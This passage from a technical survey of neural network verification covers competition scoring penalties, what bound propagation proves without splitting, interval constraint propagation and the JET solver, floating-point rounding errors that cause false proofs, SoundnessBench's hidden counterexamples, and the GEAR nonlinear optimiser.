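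Penalties for rejected answers decided third place. NeuralSAT settled 89% of the SafeNLP instances correctly, but 86 rejected answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If those answers had counted as "unknown", it would have gained 89.2 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT. The winner, αβ-CROWN, also lost points this way on SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. It settled 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck settled 53, but one rejected answer left αβ-CROWN with 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

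### What bound propagation proves without splitting

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN. If all three fail, it reports "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into subproblems.

It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as αβ-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% of αβ-CROWN's 1,982. An attack is usually enough to show that a property fails. Most of the proofs needed a method beyond a single set of linear bounds.

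The 27% is somewhat too low as an estimate of what bound propagation can do. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks exclude every instance that a CROWN-style method could easily prove. Without those three benchmarks, SuperSimple's share rises to 34%. SuperSimple also ran on the machine without a GPU, so it may have timed out on some larger networks.

The share varies widely between benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 120 properties of malware classifiers, one fewer than αβ-CROWN, so splitting hardly matters there. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and αβ-CROWN proved 139. On NN4Sys, they proved 26 and 194.

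### Few inputs and many inputs

The next table gives the percentage of instances each tool settled in each of seven benchmarks. A dash means the tool either did not take part or settled nothing. TLL contains networks built from a lattice of linear functions, and LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft.

| Benchmark | Inputs | αβ-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
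|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 96.9 | 43.8 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| LSNC | 6 | 100 | – | 10.0 | 11.2 | – | – |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 100 | 89.2 | 96.9 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 52.5 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 88.5 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | – | – |

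Several kinds of method do about equally well on problems with few inputs. On these problems, αβ-CROWN splits the input region and bounds the pieces in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that once the pieces are small enough, a linear bound is often tight enough for each. αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, taking at most 116 seconds per instance, whereas Reluplex had needed more than five days for property 1 alone.

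On the image networks, no tool settled 90% of the instances. The set-based tools fell furthest behind, and CORA and nnenum have no results there. When an input has thousands of pixels, the verifier has to split neurons, and then how fast it computes each bound matters most.

The number of inputs only partly explains how hard a benchmark is. LSNC has only six, but its regions are large and a proof can take millions of cases. Only αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck settled more than 12% of the benchmark. A larger network is not always harder to verify, either. αβ-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG16 regions vary only one pixel, while the transformers have more complicated nonlinear operations and their benchmark excludes easy cases.

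The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, into networks much like the one in the NP-completeness proof. αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool, Bright, each settled all 100 without running into exponential worst cases. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, so the result is weak evidence of how these tools would perform on the hardest instances.

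### Reading the scores

A competition score measures a team's whole entry, including its settings. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's team, for example, picks its starting method based on the network and input size. NeuralSAT uses the same settings for every benchmark, so its score is closer to what a new user would get.

The totals also favour tools that support many kinds of network. PyRAT has results on all 24 benchmarks and averaged 76 points on them, while CORA has results on 13 and averaged 81 on those. The average favours tools that skip hard benchmarks or fail on them completely. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but neither the total nor the average is a fair measure of how good zonotopes are.

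The choice of benchmarks may also help some teams. The αβ-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, but a team probably knows the ones it proposed better than its rivals do.

The leading tools combine so many techniques that their scores cannot show how much each one contributed. The tests that switch clipping or lookahead on and off inside one tool are better evidence of each technique's effect.

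Some wrong answers may also go unnoticed. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than αβ-CROWN could prove. That earned ACT the full 100 points and cut αβ-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5. ACT had ten answers rejected on other benchmarks. But the proposers of this one had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof, and nobody knows whether all 200 of ACT's answers are right.

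## Interval constraint programming and rounding errors

Interval constraint programming gives each variable a domain, which is an interval of possible values, and uses the constraints to shrink these domains. The negated property is one of the constraints, so a limit on a network's output can narrow the domains of its inputs. The arithmetic is simple enough for a solver to round every bound outwards, which prevents rounding errors from causing a false proof. Few of the leading verifiers round this way. JET, a new solver that does so on a graphics processor, so far settles only very small problems.

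### Shrinking domains in both directions

Each constraint has a propagator, a procedure that shrinks the domains of the constraint's variables. Tsao and Talbot require that a propagator never widen a domain and never remove a value that belongs to a solution. For a sum such as p = q + r, the propagator narrows each variable's domain using the domains of the other two. For a = ReLU(z), it applies any upper limit on a to z as well. If a must be positive, it also sets z equal to a.

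We can use the running example to ask whether the output can reach 1.2. The constraints are z = y − x, a = ReLU(z), v = x + a and v ≥ 1.2, with x and y in [0, 1]. A forward pass gives v the interval [0, 2], and the last constraint cuts this to [1.2, 2]. The first backward pass then goes as follows:

- Since v = x + a and a is at most 1, x must be at least 0.2. Since x is at most 1, a must also be at least 0.2.
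- Since a is positive, the neuron is active, so z equals a and is at least 0.2.
- Since y = x + z, y must be at least 0.4. Since y is at most 1, neither x nor z can exceed 0.8.

The unstable neuron is now stable, and the solver has not split anything. A forward pass lowers the upper bounds on a and v, and the solver repeats the process.

| | x | y | z | a | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [1.2, 2] |
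| Round 1 | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.4, 1] | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.8] | [1.2, 1.6] |
| Round 2 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.8, 1] | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] | [1.2, 1.2] |

In the third round, x and z must both be at least 0.6, so y must be at least 1.2. But y cannot exceed 1, so the output never reaches 1.2. A forward pass with intervals gives an upper bound of 2, and a single pass of Neurify or DeepZ gives 1.5. Each step of interval constraint propagation is still subject to the dependency problem, but the backward steps apply the limit y ≤ 1 repeatedly and rule out more values each time.

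A limit closer to the true maximum takes more rounds to prove. For a limit of 1 + δ, each round raises the lower bounds on x and a by δ, so a limit of 1.01 takes 50 rounds. At a limit of exactly 1, no domain shrinks and the solver has to split. Splitting can't complete the proof either, because closed intervals can't distinguish "above 1" from "at least 1", and the output equals 1 wherever x or y is 1.

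### Comparison with the two main families

Forward bound propagation uses the property only at the end, when it compares the output bounds with the limit. Tsao and Talbot present two-way propagation as an advantage over most symbolic methods, but some leading tools now also use the property earlier. CORA uses it to shrink the input region, and Kaulen and colleagues list clipping as αβ-CROWN's new feature for 2025. Both tools work with linear expressions in the inputs, so a single step can use relations between variables that separate intervals lose.

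An integer encoding also represents the network and the property together, but it needs a binary variable for each unstable neuron. A constraint solver works with max(0, z) directly, and it can handle sigmoid or tanh the same way, with a propagator for that function.

When propagation stalls, Tsao and Talbot split only the inputs, since these determine every other value in the network. This keeps the search simple, but like other input-splitting methods, it scales poorly to networks with many inputs.

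### How rounding can break a proof

The methods in earlier sections are sound in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0 instead of 1. A verifier that computed an output this way could report a proof that the output is below 0.5, even though its exact value is 1.

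Directed rounding prevents this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The sum then lies in [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the difference in [0, 2], which contains the correct value, 1. The interval is loose, but any proof based on it is valid.

Near 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Rounding usually does not change the answer if a property holds by a wide margin. It is most dangerous when the margin is close to zero or when errors accumulate over many operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers.

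Integer solvers have rounding errors too. Tsao and Talbot gave the commercial solver Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its answer with that of IBEX, an interval solver whose solution boxes each contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values fell outside the closest box, but only by a few parts in 10¹⁴, and Gurobi accepts approximate solutions by design. The test shows that Gurobi's answers are not rigorous, but it gives little idea of how often this would invalidate a verification result, because the equations have nothing to do with neural networks.

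Among the leading verifiers, PyRAT uses directed rounding on a CPU. Its GPU version does not, because it relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over rounding.

### JET

Tsao and Talbot built JET to provide directed rounding on a GPU. It extends Turbo, their group's GPU solver for whole-number problems, to variables with continuous ranges. For each box of inputs, JET does the following:

1. It runs the propagators forwards and backwards, with outward rounding. If a domain becomes empty, the box contains no counterexample and JET discards it.
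2. Otherwise, it runs the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, JET reports a counterexample and stops.
3. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the widest input range and puts both parts back on the list. If the box is already narrower than 10⁻⁶, JET records it as unknown instead.

JET reports a proof only if it has discarded every box. If no boxes are left to split but some remain unknown, it returns "unknown", and the user can try again with a smaller minimum width.

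### A test on nine instances

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose instances come from random 3-SAT formulas. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark is meant to catch wrong answers. Its creator, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, so the correct answer to every instance is known in advance. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons.

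The test used nine of the 100 instances, three from each of three size groups, with a five-minute limit per instance. Tsao and Talbot switched off the other tools' counterexample attacks so that the comparison would measure only their solving methods. They left most other settings at their defaults.

| Tool | Hardware | Correct | Wrong | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
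| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| αβ-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| αβ-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Every wrong answer was a false proof on one of two small instances that have a counterexample. JET found both counterexamples and settled no other instance. It made no errors, but it also produced no proofs, so the test gives little evidence about whether its proofs would be correct, and the case for trusting them rests on its design.

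Nine instances are too few to estimate error rates, and the test did not use the teams' competition settings. With those settings, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each settled all 100 instances correctly in both 2025 and 2026. The competition settings combine attacks with an integer solver, whereas the errors here came from αβ-CROWN's default branch-and-bound search.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, which is plausible because these instances have no margin. Each network has a second output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, and a counterexample must bring this output down to 0. A lower bound that is too high by even 10⁻⁸ would wrongly rule the counterexample out. But a tool that treated "at most 0" as "below 0" would make the same mistake in exact arithmetic, and the test does not distinguish the two causes. Neither do the PyRAT results, because PyRAT's CPU version,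 which rounds safely, avoided the two false proofs only by running out of time. Switching the processor between rounding modes is slow, which partly explains the timeouts.

Tsao and Talbot give two likely reasons for JET's own timeouts. The first is the size of the constraint network. JET breaks every constraint into pieces with at most three variables because these suit a GPU. A weighted sum therefore needs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The largest SAT ReLU networks have around 35,000 weights and biases, which could mean about 70,000 constraints.

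The second reason is that intervals are loose. The network in the NP-completeness proof checks that a variable p is 0 or 1 by computing ReLU(2p − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2p). This sum never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 because it ignores that the two ReLUs can't both equal 1 at the same time. Halving the range of p removes the error for that variable alone. If the benchmark's networks use a similar check, as their neuron counts suggest, JET may have to halve the ranges of most of the variables, of which there are up to 100, before it can discard anything. Tsao and Talbot plan to try other ways of breaking up the weighted sums, as well as domains that record relations between neurons.

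### The network that actually runs

Even with directed rounding, a proof covers only the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with its own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the deployed one.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a verifier computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 in that order. Every step is exact, so even with directed rounding it gets an interval containing only 1. If the deployed network adds the 1 before it subtracts, its output in single precision is 0. The verifier's bound is correct for the mathematical sum but excludes the program's actual output. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the output depends on the order in which the deployed program performs the operations.

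That order can depend on the hardware and software, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. *TAO* (2025) notes that developers can force a network to give the same result every time, but this slows the network considerably and takes considerable engineering work. Interval arithmetic bounds the deployed output if the verifier knows which order of operations gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying deployed networks is much harder computationally, and they know of no method that is sound when the order varies at random. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed output.

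Tsao and Talbot cite this work as a reason for building JET, but JET does not solve the problem the work describes, because it protects only against rounding errors in the verifier. Protecting against rounding errors in the deployed network would require a model of how that network runs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

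### Errors that are not about rounding

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false proofs, which are hard to notice when no other tool can find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training networks to contain counterexamples at known locations. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network robust everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that neither a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second suite of attacks could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Other instances in the benchmark have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

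Three tools reported proofs for instances with a hidden counterexample. When splitting on neurons, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported such false proofs for 10 of the 206 instances, all in networks with average-pooling layers. These layers replace small patches of an image with their average. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to a library that both tools use. Its code handled only patches that don't overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed this.

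The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause. That version had also reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, and the organisers later found that result unsound. PyRAT made no errors in the tests, though it could not run the transformers.

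Directed rounding would not have prevented the pooling error, because the code bounded the wrong function. Tests with known answers can catch such mistakes, but only in the kinds of network they include. Most of the 26 networks exposed no errors.

### A stricter check on counterexamples

Rounding also affects how the verification competition judges answers. In earlier years, a counterexample counted even if it fell outside the stated limits, as long as it was within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem. In the running example, the input x = 1.00005, y = 0 gives an output of 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, this would count as a counterexample to a property that is true.

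For 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and check the output against the property. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If it only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that submitted it still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

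Two tools that give contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points when the margin is tiny. In the running example, a tool could submit x = y = 1, where the output is 1, and earn full points for a violation that does not exist. The new rule does protect tools that correctly prove such a property. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise because the reference run uses limited precision and another machine might give a slightly different output.

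A claimed proof gets no comparable check. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Tools that do this already exist, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each works only with a particular verifier.

### Bound propagation inside a general solver

JET applies a general-purpose solving technique to neural networks. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses the linear bound propagation of αβ-CROWN to solve general nonlinear optimisation problems. The problems have continuous variables in bounded ranges, and their formulas can contain products, quotients, logarithms and trigonometric functions.

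Verification methods need several additions to do this. Suppose the task is to minimise x over [0, 1], subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½, but a bound on x alone stays at 0 for every box that contains 0, however small. GEAR adds a multiple of the constraint to the objective, as β-CROWN does with its split conditions. With a multiplier of 1, the expression becomes x + (½ − x), which is ½ everywhere. GEAR also uses the constraints to clip the boxes, much as a propagator shrinks domains. It can discard a box if its bounds show that no point there satisfies every constraint, or that no point there improves on the best solution found so far. The second test needs a solution to compare with, so GEAR also searches for good points that satisfy all the constraints.

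Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems from two standard collections, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. GEAR solved 421, ahead of Gurobi with 401 and the open-source solver SCIP with 364. It solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR also solved 16 problems, all containing exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms, that none of the six general solvers in the comparison could solve.

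Like αβ-CROWN, GEAR accepts looser bounds so that it can compute them for many boxes at once, while a conventional solver gets a tighter bound for each box from a linear program. GEAR worked well on highly nonlinear problems with few constraints. Conventional solvers did better on large structured problems, such as water networks, and GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. GEAR also takes a few seconds to start, while the fastest conventional solvers finish many easy problems in under a tenth of a second.

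Bound propagation accounts for only part of the result. With only a standard attack added, it solved none of the 505 problems. Adding preliminary simplification and several CPU-based components brought the total to 219, and bounds and clipping that use the constraints later added another 97. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting any boxes. The conventional solvers ran only on the CPU, while GEAR also used a high-end graphics card.

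GEAR's standard of proof is looser than JET's. It counts a problem as solved when its solution satisfies the constraints to within 10⁻⁶ and its upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by at most about 0.01%. That is enough for most engineering problems, but a verifier that allowed such errors could not be trusted on a property with almost no margin.
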